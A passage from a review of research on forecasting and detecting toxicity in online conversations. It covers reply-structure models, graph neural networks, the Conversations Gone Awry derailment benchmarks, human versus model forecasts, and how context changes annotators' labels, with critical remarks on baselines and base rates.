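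A warning after ten replies would come early. Half of the news conversations had ten replies within five minutes, and half of the midterms ones had them within an hour. Reaching 100 replies took 30 minutes for news and 130 minutes for midterms. Accuracy fell as the models received more of the conversation, especially for news. Saveski and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer conversations are long enough to train on (36,000 news conversations for the 100-reply version, compared with 149,000 for the ten-reply version) and because the matching becomes finer, which makes the task harder.

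The researchers propose using the forecasts to show risky conversations to fewer people, or to alert whoever started them. An alert seems more defensible than a penalty because nearly four in ten predictions are wrong.

### Choosing between two replies

To control for topic, Saveski and colleagues designed another test that compares two replies in the same conversation, one toxic and one not. In the fishing quota example, the pair could be Dee's reply to Ben (post 3) and Cem's second insult to Ana (post 6). The model receives a description of the conversation as it stood just before each reply, including who is about to answer whom, but not the words of the reply. From this, it must pick the toxic reply. Both replies share an opening tweet, so the model cannot use that tweet to tell them apart.

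The researchers used 96,520 pairs from the news collection and 50,143 from the midterms, with at most one pair per conversation. They left out direct replies to the opening tweet. The table shows how often the model picked correctly with different inputs.

| Inputs | News | Midterms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.2% | 73.7% |
| Everything except the state of the conversation | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| State of the conversation only | 67.6% | 70.5% |
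| Relationship between the replier and the person they answer | 63.3% | 64.3% |
| Accounts in common with toxic and non-toxic participants | 59.5% | 61.5% |
| Reply graph | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Reply tree | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| Follow graph | 52.7% | 53.1% |

The state of the conversation is the number of replies so far and how many of them were toxic, including those to and from the person about to reply. It depends mostly on text scores. Saveski and colleagues treat the other inputs as structural. They conclude that structure predicts about as well as the state of the conversation, and that using both predicts better than using either alone.

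Some of the structural inputs still depend on text scores, though. The inputs about the replier and the person they answer include whether that person's tweet was toxic and how often the two had already exchanged toxic replies. Other inputs count the replier's links to participants who had posted something toxic. Predictions from the reply tree inputs, which contain no toxicity information, were right only 53% of the time. Who is answering whom, and how they have behaved so far, predicts toxicity much better here than the shape of the tree does.

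The test also assumes that the platform knows who will reply next. That assumption suits the use Saveski and colleagues have in mind, which is to order the branches of a conversation differently for each reader and put those most likely to provoke that reader at the bottom. It is less suited to a moderator who wants to know whether anyone is about to post an insult.

Models trained on one collection worked fairly well on the other. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in the test with pairs and by 1.7% to 6.2% in the forecasts of whole conversations. Both collections consist of American, mostly political conversations from 2018 and 2019, so these results are little evidence of how well the models would work for other countries or subjects.

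### Elections and football

Etta and colleagues predicted whether the next comment would be toxic in their dataset of Italian conversations about the 2022 election and football. They reasoned that a feature such as depth means something different in a thread of 20 comments than in one of 2,000, so they trained separate models for four stages of a conversation: comments 1 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000 and 1,001 to 10,000. They did not discuss the results for the earliest stage, because conversations may not have a settled pattern that early.

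The researchers paired each toxic comment with a harmless one from the same stage of the same conversation. When a conversation had no harmless comments left, they chose one at random from another conversation. The models could therefore perform somewhat better by recognizing toxic conversations, an advantage that the pairs used by Saveski and colleagues rule out.

| Topic | F1 on Twitter | F1 on YouTube |
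|---|---|---|
| Election | 0.72–0.78 | 0.70–0.76 |
| Football | 0.79–0.84 | 0.77–0.84 |

The right baseline for these F1 scores is 0.67 rather than 0.50, because a program that flags every comment in a half-toxic test set has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The election models score only slightly higher. Splitting conversations into stages helped reliably only for comments 11 to 100, where the specialized models did at least as well as a single model trained on all stages.

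To see which features mattered, Etta and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time and retrained the models. Shuffling the share of earlier comments that were toxic reduced F1 by an average of 22%. The next most important features were how far toxic comments were from the opening post (2%) and whether toxic comments tended to reply to each other (1%). All three depend on Perspective's scores for earlier comments.

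A 22% fall from 0.75 leaves an F1 of about 0.59, or 0.53 if the fall was 22 percentage points. Tossing a coin for each comment would score 0.50. The models still had all the other features, including size, depth, the Wiener index and the number of users, so together those features must have contributed little. Saveski and colleagues' forecasts of whole conversations avoid this problem by matching on early toxicity, which may be why their accuracy looks much less impressive.

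Etta and colleagues also tested each topic's models on the other topic. On Twitter, F1 rose by 8% when models trained on the election were tested on football, and fell by 8% in the other direction. The researchers conclude that models trained on a divisive topic generalize better, but football was the easier topic, so any model would tend to score higher on football and lower on the election. On YouTube, F1 fell in both directions, by 9% for election models and 7% for football models, which contradicts the paper's general claim that models trained on the election can be applied to other topics without getting worse.

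### Message passing

For the models described so far, a researcher has to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, such as its depth or density. A graph neural network works on the graph directly. Each node starts with a vector that describes it, and each layer of the network updates that vector using the vectors of the node's neighbours. This is called message passing.

Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025), in *Graphically Speaking*, applied the method to Reddit threads. Each node is a comment, its starting vector comes from BERT, and the links follow the replies. In every layer, a comment's new vector is

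new vector of *m* = *f*( Σ α<sub>mn</sub> **W** **x**<sub>n</sub> ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours *n* of comment *m*, **x**<sub>n</sub> is a neighbour's current vector, **W** is a matrix that the network learns and *f* is a fixed function. The weights α<sub>mn</sub> add up to one and determine how much attention the comment pays to each neighbour. The network learns how to set them.

Each layer adds information to a comment from posts one link further away. In the fishing quota example, the first layer passes information from Ana's answer (post 5) to Cem's second insult (post 6), and from Cem's first insult (post 4) to Ana's answer. The second layer then passes the information from post 4 on to post 6, and a third layer adds information from the opening post. Nouri and colleagues link the opening post directly to every comment, so its information reaches them all in the first layer.

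The best network had three layers and an F1 of 0.76 at identifying comments that trained annotators had labelled abusive. Three layers typically let the network use information from a group of five comments when classifying each one. Because the network reads the text of comments that people have already posted, its score reflects how well structure and text together detect abuse, not how well structure alone can forecast it.

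Some graph neural networks do not use the shape of the thread. *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (Chen and Yu, 2025) links comments by the similarity of their text, regardless of who replied to whom. *Predicting Hate Intensity of Twitter Conversation Threads* (Meng, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, uses both reply chains and text to forecast how much hatred a tweet will attract in later replies.

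The highest accuracy for a forecast comes from *Online conversations* (Alkhabaz, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Illinois that studied the same number of Twitter threads and users as Saveski and colleagues did. Alkhabaz defines "terminating conversational structures" based on how people take turns, and reports that the first two in a thread are enough to predict its future toxicity with about 88% accuracy. Graph neural networks also did better than gradient-boosted trees.

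An accuracy of 88% is not necessarily an improvement on 61.6%. If 88% of threads stay below the toxicity threshold, a program that always predicts "not toxic" is also right 88% of the time. The two figures would be comparable only if both studies had balanced their classes and matched threads on early toxicity. The thesis also found that most threads contain no conversational structure as it defines the term, so a forecast that requires two such structures covers only a minority of threads.

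### Conversations that share users

Message passing can also run between conversations. *DeTox-Fed* (Leonidou, Salamanos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts and use software such as Mastodon and Pleroma. Each node is a whole conversation, and two conversations are neighbours if they share participants. The researchers removed links that could easily be due to chance.

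Each server trains the network on its own conversations and sends only the updated weights to a coordinator, which combines them. The posts and the moderators' decisions stay on their own servers. The system classifies conversations that have already happened, and one of its inputs is the tone of the last post, so it detects toxicity rather than forecasting it.

The researchers tested which inputs mattered, measuring performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic conversations.

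| Inputs | Pleroma | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Reply tree | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| Reply tree and user activity | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Reply tree, user activity and sentiment | 69.6% | 74.3% |
| All of these, plus length, number of users and reply speed | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| Everything except the reply tree | 70.1% | 68.8% |

Sentiment, which a language model infers from the text of the posts, made the biggest difference on Pleroma. The reply tree did not help there once the other inputs were available, but removing it on Mastodon lowered performance by almost six points. The Mastodon conversations were about the 2024 US presidential election and the war in Ukraine, and the researchers had collected replies only two levels deep, so the trees that helped were incomplete. Every comparison included the links between conversations, so none of them shows whether those links help.

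The labels also mean that a model can do well partly by learning which conversations are long. Leonidou and colleagues scored each post with Detoxify and counted a conversation as toxic if the opening post was toxic, or if at least one reply was toxic and toxic replies made up at least 1% of the total. In a conversation with up to 100 replies, a single toxic post is enough, and longer conversations are more likely to contain one by chance, as in the study by Salehabadi and colleagues.

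When the researchers raised the minimum conversation length on Pleroma from two posts to ten, precision for toxic conversations rose from 54% to 83%, while recall barely changed. A higher share of toxic conversations in the data would produce this increase even if the model were no better at telling toxic conversations from non-toxic ones.

Leonidou and colleagues compared their system, DeTox-Fed, with GraphNLI, which reads each post along with a sample of other posts from the same reply tree. GraphNLI scored 90% on Pleroma and 92% on Mastodon, far above DeTox-Fed. But GraphNLI was trained on Detoxify's scores for individual posts, and the researchers had used the same scores to decide which conversations were toxic, so it was mostly reproducing Detoxify's output.

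The researchers then used labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. On a sample of 500 conversations, it had agreed with three of the researchers more than the other models they tried had. Against these labels, GraphNLI scored only 65% on Pleroma and 69% on Mastodon, while DeTox-Fed, trained on the new labels, scored 70% and 78%. When the researchers adjusted GraphNLI's rule for combining posts to suit the new labels, it scored 74.5% on Pleroma, ahead of DeTox-Fed, and 74.1% on Mastodon, behind it.

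Language models can also classify the conversations. Given 20 examples from each server, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74% on Pleroma and 80% on Mastodon against Detoxify's labels, though on balanced test sets that DeTox-Fed did not use. The main reasons to use DeTox-Fed are privacy and price. It costs about $0.13 per thousand conversations, including training, compared with $1.09 to $8.82 for the commercial language models.

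### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The scores in these studies answer different questions:

| Study | What the model predicts | Source of labels | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saveski and colleagues, conversations | Whether the rest is more toxic than in matched conversations | Perspective | Balanced | Accuracy 59.9–61.6% |
| Saveski and colleagues, pairs | Which of two replies is toxic | Perspective | Balanced, no borderline tweets | Accuracy 68.0–70.5% |
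| Etta and colleagues, Twitter election | Whether the next comment is toxic | Perspective | Balanced, no borderline comments | F1 0.72–0.78 |
| Leonidou and colleagues, all inputs | Whether a past conversation was toxic | Detoxify | Not balanced | Macro-F1 69.5–74.6% |

The choice of target can determine which inputs appear useful. In *Forecasting “Neg Storms”*, Akter, Singh and Atrey used the first ten comments of 1,969 Instagram threads and 199 Reddit threads to predict later bursts of toxicity, measured in toxic comments per second. Timing gave an AUC of 0.76, the content of the comments 0.70 and both together 0.80. But if 10% of comments are toxic in two threads, a thread with 1,000 comments an hour has 100 times as many toxic comments per second as one with 10. Early timing shows which threads are busy, so it has an advantage with this target that it might not have in predicting the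 share of toxic comments. Some of the timing inputs, such as the time between toxic comments, also used toxicity labels.

Testing on balanced data can make a model look much more precise than it would be at the real rate of toxicity. Suppose one of Etta and colleagues' election models has a precision and a recall of 75% on balanced data, which means it wrongly flags 25% of harmless comments. At the 3.4% base rate of their Twitter election data, the model would correctly flag 255 of every 10,000 comments and wrongly flag 2,415, so fewer than one in ten flagged comments would be toxic. Its F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.17.

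Even this estimate is optimistic, because the test left out the hard cases. Etta and colleagues dropped comments that Perspective scored from 0.2 up to 0.6, and Saveski and colleagues dropped tweets between 0.25 and 0.75 when they made their pairs. Dropping them is reasonable in research because it removes many doubtful labels, but a platform also has to deal with posts like these.

A structural model trained on a text classifier's labels learns to predict that classifier's output. Suppose people are discussing Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, and Perspective flags many of the posts that mention the title. Flagged posts early in the thread will then predict flagged posts later, and the model will appear to have forecast toxicity although nobody has been rude. Errors that depend on a comment's depth, like those Yue and Vance found in Haiku's labels, could mislead a model that uses structure alone.

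Independent labels avoid this problem. *Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings* (Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour, 2025) used French chat messages annotated for abuse and built a graph for each message of who was talking to whom in the surrounding conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best F1 was 80.6 with the graph alone, 81.0 with the text alone and 87.1 with both. This is good evidence that the structure around a message can help identify abuse that its words do not reveal. It is weaker evidence that structure can give early warnings, because the model also uses the conversation around the message, whereas a moderator trying to prevent an insult has only what came before it.

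## Forecasting personal attacks as a conversation unfolds

The standard test of early warning is the Conversations Gone Awry task. A model receives a civil discussion one comment at a time and must raise an alert before anyone makes a personal attack, or raise none if no attack comes. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler version, in which the model read only the first comment and the first reply. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) turned the task into a forecast that the model updates after each comment.

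In the running version of the task, the model has no information about when the discussion will end. After every comment, it estimates the probability that an attack will come at some point, and it raises an alert if the estimate is above a threshold. An early alert relies on little evidence, but if the model waits for more, the next comment may be the attack. A single alert determines how the conversation is scored, even if the estimate drops again one comment later. The alert counts as correct if the conversation later ends in an attack and as a false alarm if not. The false positive rate is therefore the share of civil conversations with at least one alert.

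One Wikipedia discussion that ended in an attack began with two editors disagreeing about whether Belgium had one political crisis between 2007 and 2011 or two. The first editor asked twice for a source. The second replied that nobody could "sanely" count two crises. None of these comments was clearly abusive, but a reader can tell that the editors were losing patience.

### How people labelled the attacks

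Zhang and colleagues rebuilt about 50 million conversations from Wikipedia's talk pages. They used Perspective to find candidate conversations in which every comment scored below 0.4 until one scored 0.6 or more. Three crowd-workers then read each candidate and judged whether the last comment attacked another participant. The researchers kept only the 14% of candidates in which all three saw an attack, and had other workers check that the earlier comments were civil.

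They paired each of these conversations with a civil one from the same talk page, so that a model can't succeed just by learning that editors quarrel more about some topics, such as politics, than others. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil later expanded the collection from 1,270 conversations to 4,188.

The second collection comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A conversation is labelled as derailed if the forum's moderators removed a comment under Rule 2, which forbids rudeness and hostility. Each derailed conversation is paired with a civil one under the same opening post. The labels are noisier than those in the first collection, because moderators can miss attacks and nobody checked that the earlier comments were civil. The original version has 6,842 conversations, and *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran,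 Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 19,578.

### The first models

In the original task, a model used the opening exchanges of two paired conversations to predict which one would end in an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that direct questions and comments starting with "you" were more common in conversations that ended in an attack, while greetings, thanks and hedges such as "I think" were more common in those that stayed civil. A model using such signs of politeness and the type of opening remark was correct 61.6% of the time. Human volunteers were correct 72% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs.

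Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's model, CRAFT, reads the whole conversation so far. It uses recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward. One network turns each comment into a vector, a second combines these vectors into a summary of the conversation, and a small classifier uses that summary to estimate the probability of a personal attack.

A version of CRAFT trained only on a few thousand labelled conversations did no better than chance, so the researchers first trained the model to write the next comment in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 66.5% on Wikipedia and 63.4% on Change My View. When they shuffled the order of comments in both training and testing, accuracy fell to 65% and 59.5%, so comment order helped, though not much on Wikipedia.

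### Thirteen models under the same rules

Later studies reported higher scores, but they were hard to compare. Some gave the model information about when the conversation would end, and some did not say whether they had tuned the threshold. Tran and colleagues tested 13 models under the same rules. These are six of them on the larger Change My View collection:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean horizon | Recovery |
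|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 | +1.6 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

Gemma2 9B, a language model from Google, has about 80 times as many weights as BERT-base, but its accuracy is only 5.7 points higher, and it raises a false alarm in a third of civil conversations. On the Wikipedia data, Gemma2 is 2.7 points more accurate (69.2% against 66.5%) but has a higher false positive rate. All the models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may exceed 71%.

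The models keep most of this accuracy without seeing the earlier comments. When Tran and colleagues gave them only the latest comment each time, Gemma2's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 68.7%, and that of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, fell from 68.9% to 67.9%. The models seem to rely largely on how tense the current comment is.

The usual training method encourages this. The models are trained on each conversation up to just before its final comment, but in the test they must forecast after every comment. They therefore never train on moments when a discussion is tense but about to calm down, and they overestimate the risk at those moments. To compensate, Tran and colleagues tuned the threshold, which averaged 0.65 across their six best models. Leaving it at 0.5 lowered these models' accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points, as much as many of the differences between models.

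Models can instead be trained on unfinished conversations. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, found that this gave earlier warnings but slightly lowered F1 when the data were of high quality, and seriously hurt performance when the data were noisy.

### Mean horizon and forecast recovery

Suppose that a model has a threshold of 0.60 and gives these estimates as a conversation unfolds:

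| After comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of an attack | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The horizon is how many comments before an attack the model raises its alert. If it raises an alert after comment 2 and comment 5 is an attack, the horizon is 3. The mean horizon is the average over all the attacks that the model forecast correctly. When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested CRAFT on Wikipedia, the mean horizon was about three comments, and more than half of the alerts came at least three hours before the attack.

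A long horizon is not necessarily good, because a program that raised an alert after every first comment would have the longest horizon possible. CRAFT has both the longest horizon and the highest false positive rate in the table above. *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?* (Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett, 2025) tested commercial language models without fine-tuning. On the original Change My View data, GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of attacks and raised alerts 5.1 comments ahead on average. But its precision was 53.7%, so it also raised an alert in about 81% of civil conversations. The larger GPT-4o did better on Wikipedia, with an accuracy of 68.3%. The models tended to mistake passionate but civil debate for a coming attack and to miss conversations that started politely and slowly turned hostile.

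Forecast recovery measures whether a model is right when it withdraws a prediction of an attack. In the example, the estimate is back below the threshold after comment 4. This is a correct recovery if the conversation stays civil, because the earlier warning was a false alarm, and an incorrect one if comment 5 is an attack. The score is the percentage of all test conversations with a correct recovery minus the percentage with an incorrect one. Gemma2 recovered correctly in 8.4% of conversations and incorrectly in 6.6%, for a score of +1.8 percentage points.

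Tran and colleagues show that this recovery score equals the accuracy of the model's last forecast minus its accuracy under the usual rule, where one alert is final. Gemma2's last forecasts were therefore right 72.8% of the time. Recovery matters for a tool that shows participants a continuously updated risk, because the tool should reflect their efforts to calm things down. It comes too late for a moderator who has already responded to the alert. The score can also be used to identify models that ignore context. Gemma2's score fell from +1.8 to −4.7 when it had only the latest comment.

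### How people compare

In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) measured how well people forecast personal attacks as a conversation unfolds. Nine student volunteers played a game in which they read a Change My View conversation one comment at a time, choosing each time whether to reveal the next comment or predict an attack. After a warm-up, each volunteer played two rounds of ten conversations, half of which ended in an attack. Both rounds used the same 84 conversations but assigned them to different people.

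In the first round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 24.4% of civil conversations. In the second, after seeing how their earlier guesses had turned out, they did so in 15.6%. Gemma2's rate on the same conversations was 36.2%. The volunteers' overall accuracy in the second round was about 70%, similar to the model's, because they missed more attacks than it did, catching only 55.6%.

Nine people each judged five civil conversations, so the 15.6% rate is seven false alarms out of 45. The margin of error runs from about 8% to 29%. The volunteers probably did raise fewer false alarms than the model, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

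A model can also raise fewer false alarms by using a stricter threshold, so fewer false alarms alone do not show better judgment. On the full test set, a threshold that cut Gemma2's false positive rate to 16.6% left its recall at 49.8%. The volunteers' recall was about six points higher at a similar false positive rate, a difference of two or three conversations out of 45.

Kim and colleagues argue that people are selective rather than generally cautious. On average, the volunteers predicted an attack when Gemma2's estimate was 0.61, while Gemma2 raised its own alerts at 0.72. The volunteers seemed to hold back when they expected the tension to ease. Gemma2's estimate fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alerts, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alerts.

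Some of that contrast would appear even if people had no foresight. The only measure of tension here is Gemma2's estimate, and Gemma2 raises an alert when that estimate is high. High estimates are often followed by lower ones, partly because some are errors. The volunteers could not see the estimates, so their alerts were less likely to coincide with the peaks. A fairer comparison uses only Gemma2's false alarms. Its estimate fell after 71.6% of all false alarms and after 78.6% of those where a volunteer had chosen to wait. This difference is in the same direction but much smaller.

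### Waiting when a calm reply is likely

Kim and colleagues built a mechanism that makes the model wait in a similar way. It works as follows:

1. Gemma2 estimates the probability of an attack after each comment. If the estimate is below the threshold, nothing happens.
2. If it is above the threshold, a second language model, fine-tuned on Change My View conversations, writes ten plausible next replies.
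3. Gemma2 adds each invented reply to the conversation and makes a new estimate.
4. If at least eight of the ten new estimates are below the threshold, the system waits for the real reply. Otherwise it raises the alert.

In one conversation about Leonardo DiCaprio's much younger girlfriends, a participant asked whether the other person thought people shouldn't be allowed to call DiCaprio creepy. Gemma2's estimate rose to 0.65, enough for an alert, but the system waited because nine of the ten invented replies were calm. The question turned out to be sincere, and the conversation stayed civil. In another conversation, about the Christian God, the system waited for the same reason after one participant told another off. The next reply brought the estimate down, but the quarrel resumed and ended with a comment that moderators removed.

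The table compares the mechanism with simpler ways of reducing false alarms on the full test set.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 alone | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| Waiting when calm replies are likely | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
| Waiting at random | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| A stricter threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% |

The mechanism raises 76 fewer false alarms per 1,000 civil conversations but misses 77 more attacks per 1,000 conversations that end in one. Accuracy stays the same because the test set has equal numbers of both kinds of conversation. A stricter threshold achieves nearly the same result without any simulation, although Kim and colleagues had to use the test data to find the right one. At the same false positive rate, the simulated replies add only 1.6 points of recall, but recall was higher with the mechanism at every setting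 they tried.

On Wikipedia, the mechanism reduced the false positive rate only from 36.7% to 35.3%, and a stricter threshold worked better. This fits the explanation that the mechanism works by anticipating recoveries, because the Wikipedia collection leaves out conversations with rude comments before the end and so contains few that became heated and then cooled down.

### Forecasting by writing the rest of the conversation

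A system can also check invented replies for an attack. Language models are much better at recognizing attacks than at forecasting them. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, trained a model called BART on the Wikipedia data. It was right 95.5% of the time when given the final comment and 65.4% of the time without it.

One approach tries to forecast attacks by generating possible continuations of a conversation and recognizing attacks in them. Mistral 7B was fine-tuned to write the continuations because ordinary chat models tend not to write insults. It wrote five for each test conversation, a classifier judged whether each one contained an attack, and the majority judgment became the forecast. On Wikipedia, accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 64.5% for a Mistral classifier without the continuations.

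That baseline looks weak. In Tran and colleagues' benchmark, the same language model's last forecasts were right 68.9% of the time on the Wikipedia data, without any continuations. Against that figure, the gain is 2.5 points, and with roughly 840 test conversations the margin of error is about three points.

The method was also tested under easier conditions than a live system would face, because it always made its forecast just before the final comment and never had to decide when to raise an alert. When Zhang, McKeown and Muresan gave it only the first two comments, accuracy was 54.5%, slightly lower than without continuations. With the first four, it was 62.5%, slightly higher than without them. Kim and colleagues tried a related approach in the running task on Change My View, averaging Gemma2's estimates over ten invented replies. Accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 70.9% for Gemma2 alone.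 Invented replies have so far been more useful for deciding when to wait than for forecasting the attack itself.

### From the test set to a real platform

Half of the conversations in these test sets end in an attack, while on most platforms attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of 20,000 conversations (5%) end in one, and that each forecaster keeps the recall and false positive rate that Kim and colleagues measured:

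| Forecaster | Attacks forecast | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 alone | 761 | 6,517 | 10% |
| Gemma2 with the waiting mechanism | 684 | 5,073 | 12% |
| Volunteers, second round | 556 | 2,964 | 16% |

Even the volunteers would be wrong about five times out of six. The real figures could be better, because the civil conversations in the test are unusually hard to classify. Each comes from the same talk page or opening post as a conversation that ended in an attack, and is about as long. A real platform also has many simple exchanges, such as a typo report followed by a thank-you. A test on an unselected sample of conversations would show how much easier these are to classify.

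Change My View is also an unusual place to study political arguments, because people go there to have their opinions challenged and its moderators enforce civility. A forecast needs several comments, but most tweets with replies in Salehabadi and colleagues' sample had only one direct reply. The Wikipedia data largely lack subtle or disputed attacks, because Perspective was used to choose the candidates and three people had to agree on each one.

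Models do not always transfer well even between these sites. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) trained RoBERTa on one site and tested it on another, averaging the results over training sets of different sizes. On Change My View, a model trained on Wikipedia had a macro-F1 of 49%, where random guessing gives 50% and a model trained on Change My View reached 65%. On Wikipedia, a model trained on Change My View did almost as well as one trained on Wikipedia (61% against 62%). On GitHub discussions among programmers, a model trained on Change My View scored 59%, compared with 71% for one trained on GitHub.

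Models transfer poorly between sites partly because they learn each site's vocabulary. Yuan and colleagues also trained models to recognize speech acts, which are what a sentence does, such as complaining or agreeing. When training on Change My View and testing on GitHub, a model that relied mainly on speech acts raised the score from 59% to 64%.

The 13 models in the benchmark read only text, with no information about who wrote each comment or whom they were answering, although reply trees and follow graphs carry some information about coming toxicity. Yuan and Singh (2023), in *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment*, added conversation structure and the distance to the attack during training, and F1 improved on two datasets. Olpadkar and colleagues list a graph-based model, which uses relationships between participants, at 66.9% on Wikipedia, 2.2 points above an earlier BERT model.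 But BERT-base reached 66.5% without a graph in Tran and colleagues' benchmark, so most of that gain could come from differences in how the studies trained and tested their models.

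## Experiments on whether earlier comments help people and classifiers judge a comment

Suppose Ana writes "I voted for the new fishing quotas" and Ben replies "You idiot." His reply is an insult. If Ana had written "I dropped my phone in the harbour trying to photograph a seal", the same reply would probably be friendly teasing. A classifier that reads only the reply has to give it the same score in both cases.

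Researchers have studied how often earlier comments change what people label as toxic, and whether a classifier becomes more accurate when it also receives those comments. The two questions can have different answers, because a classifier can fail to use information that people find helpful.

### How context changes people's labels

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two separate groups of crowd-workers label the same 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the discussion's title and the parent comment (the one it replies to). Three people in each group judged each comment. The group without context labelled 11 comments toxic (4.4%), and the group with context labelled 16 toxic (6.4%). The groups' labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and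 four only without it.

One editor worried that readers might misinterpret a picture of a flame above a gay pride emblem. To find out how, another editor asked whether it might mean "Burn a gay". This reply looks like abuse on its own, but it was one of the comments that became harmless when read with the comment before it.

Some of the 13 changes may have nothing to do with context, because two groups of people who both saw only the comment would also sometimes disagree. The nine-to-four split is also weak evidence that context shifts labels in one direction, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. In a larger and more convincing experiment, workers labelled 10,000 comments without context and a different 10,000 with it, and found 59 toxic comments in the first set and 151 in the second.

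*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) found the opposite on Twitter. Crowd-workers labelled 8,018 tweets, each with at least one earlier tweet in its thread, as abusive or not after reading the preceding tweets. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without context. Workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) as abusive without the thread, but only 800 (10%) with it.

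Much of the difference comes from swearing. The correlation between profanity and an abusive label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. In one thread, a user planned to phone and swear at somebody who had ignored an email. Another user replied as the person being called, swearing back and hanging up. The reply looks aggressive only to someone who hasn't seen the first tweet.

In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) reviewed the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed. One of the researchers judged that context was needed in 55% of these cases. In 31%, the annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and in 14% the tweet was unclear even with context. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that context was decisive for about 590 tweets, or 7% of the total, which is not far from the 5.2% on Wikipedia.

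### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The simplest explanation is that the Wikipedia sample had few toxic labels for context to remove, since people called only 11 of the 250 comments toxic. The table shows how often labels changed in each direction. The Twitter figures combine Menini and colleagues' totals with the 1,070 changes that Anuchitanukul and colleagues counted.

| | Wikipedia | Twitter |
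|---|---|---|
| Toxic or abusive without context | 11 | 1,472 |
| Became harmless with context | 4 (36%) | 871 (59%) |
| Harmless without context | 239 | 6,546 |
| Became toxic or abusive with context | 9 (3.8%) | 199 (3.0%) |

Context changed labels from harmless to toxic at nearly the same rate on both platforms. It changed labels from toxic to harmless more often on Twitter, but the Wikipedia rate is based on only 11 comments. If the Twitter rates applied everywhere, context would raise the share of comments labeled toxic where that share is below about 5% without context, and lower it where the share is higher. Without context, the share is below 5% in both Wikipedia samples and far above it in the tweets.

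Comments on news sites fit the same pattern. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, took 10,000 comments already labelled without context and had other raters label them alongside the parent comment. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. According to Yue and Vance, the original raters called 7.2% of these replies toxic, while those who saw the parent called 1.2% toxic. The two sets of raters worked on different projects, so different standards may explain part of the fall. The 2020 study found a rise, although Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with it.

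The choice of tweets may also have exaggerated how often context makes a tweet seem harmless. Menini and colleagues started from an older collection and could still retrieve fewer than 40% of its abusive tweets, compared with 55% of the others. If users and Twitter had removed the worst abuse, more of what remained would be swearing among friends, which people can easily recognize as harmless when they see the earlier tweets.

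The instructions also differed. The Wikipedia workers judged toxicity, which can include sarcasm and condescension, while the Twitter workers judged abuse, a stronger word. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also asked the group with context whether the parent was more or less toxic than the comment, because workers had tended to ignore the context in early trials. This question may have made the workers in that group look harder for toxicity.

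The amount of context is a less likely explanation. Menini and colleagues point out that people who saw the earlier tweets called 12% of tweets abusive when the thread had one earlier tweet, 10% when it had two to five, and 6% when it had more. But much of this trend was also there when people didn't see the earlier tweets, with figures of 20%, 18% and 14%. Tweets with one earlier tweet most closely match the Wikipedia design, and the share called abusive still fell from 20% to 12% when people saw that earlier tweet.

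### Three ways to give a classifier the context

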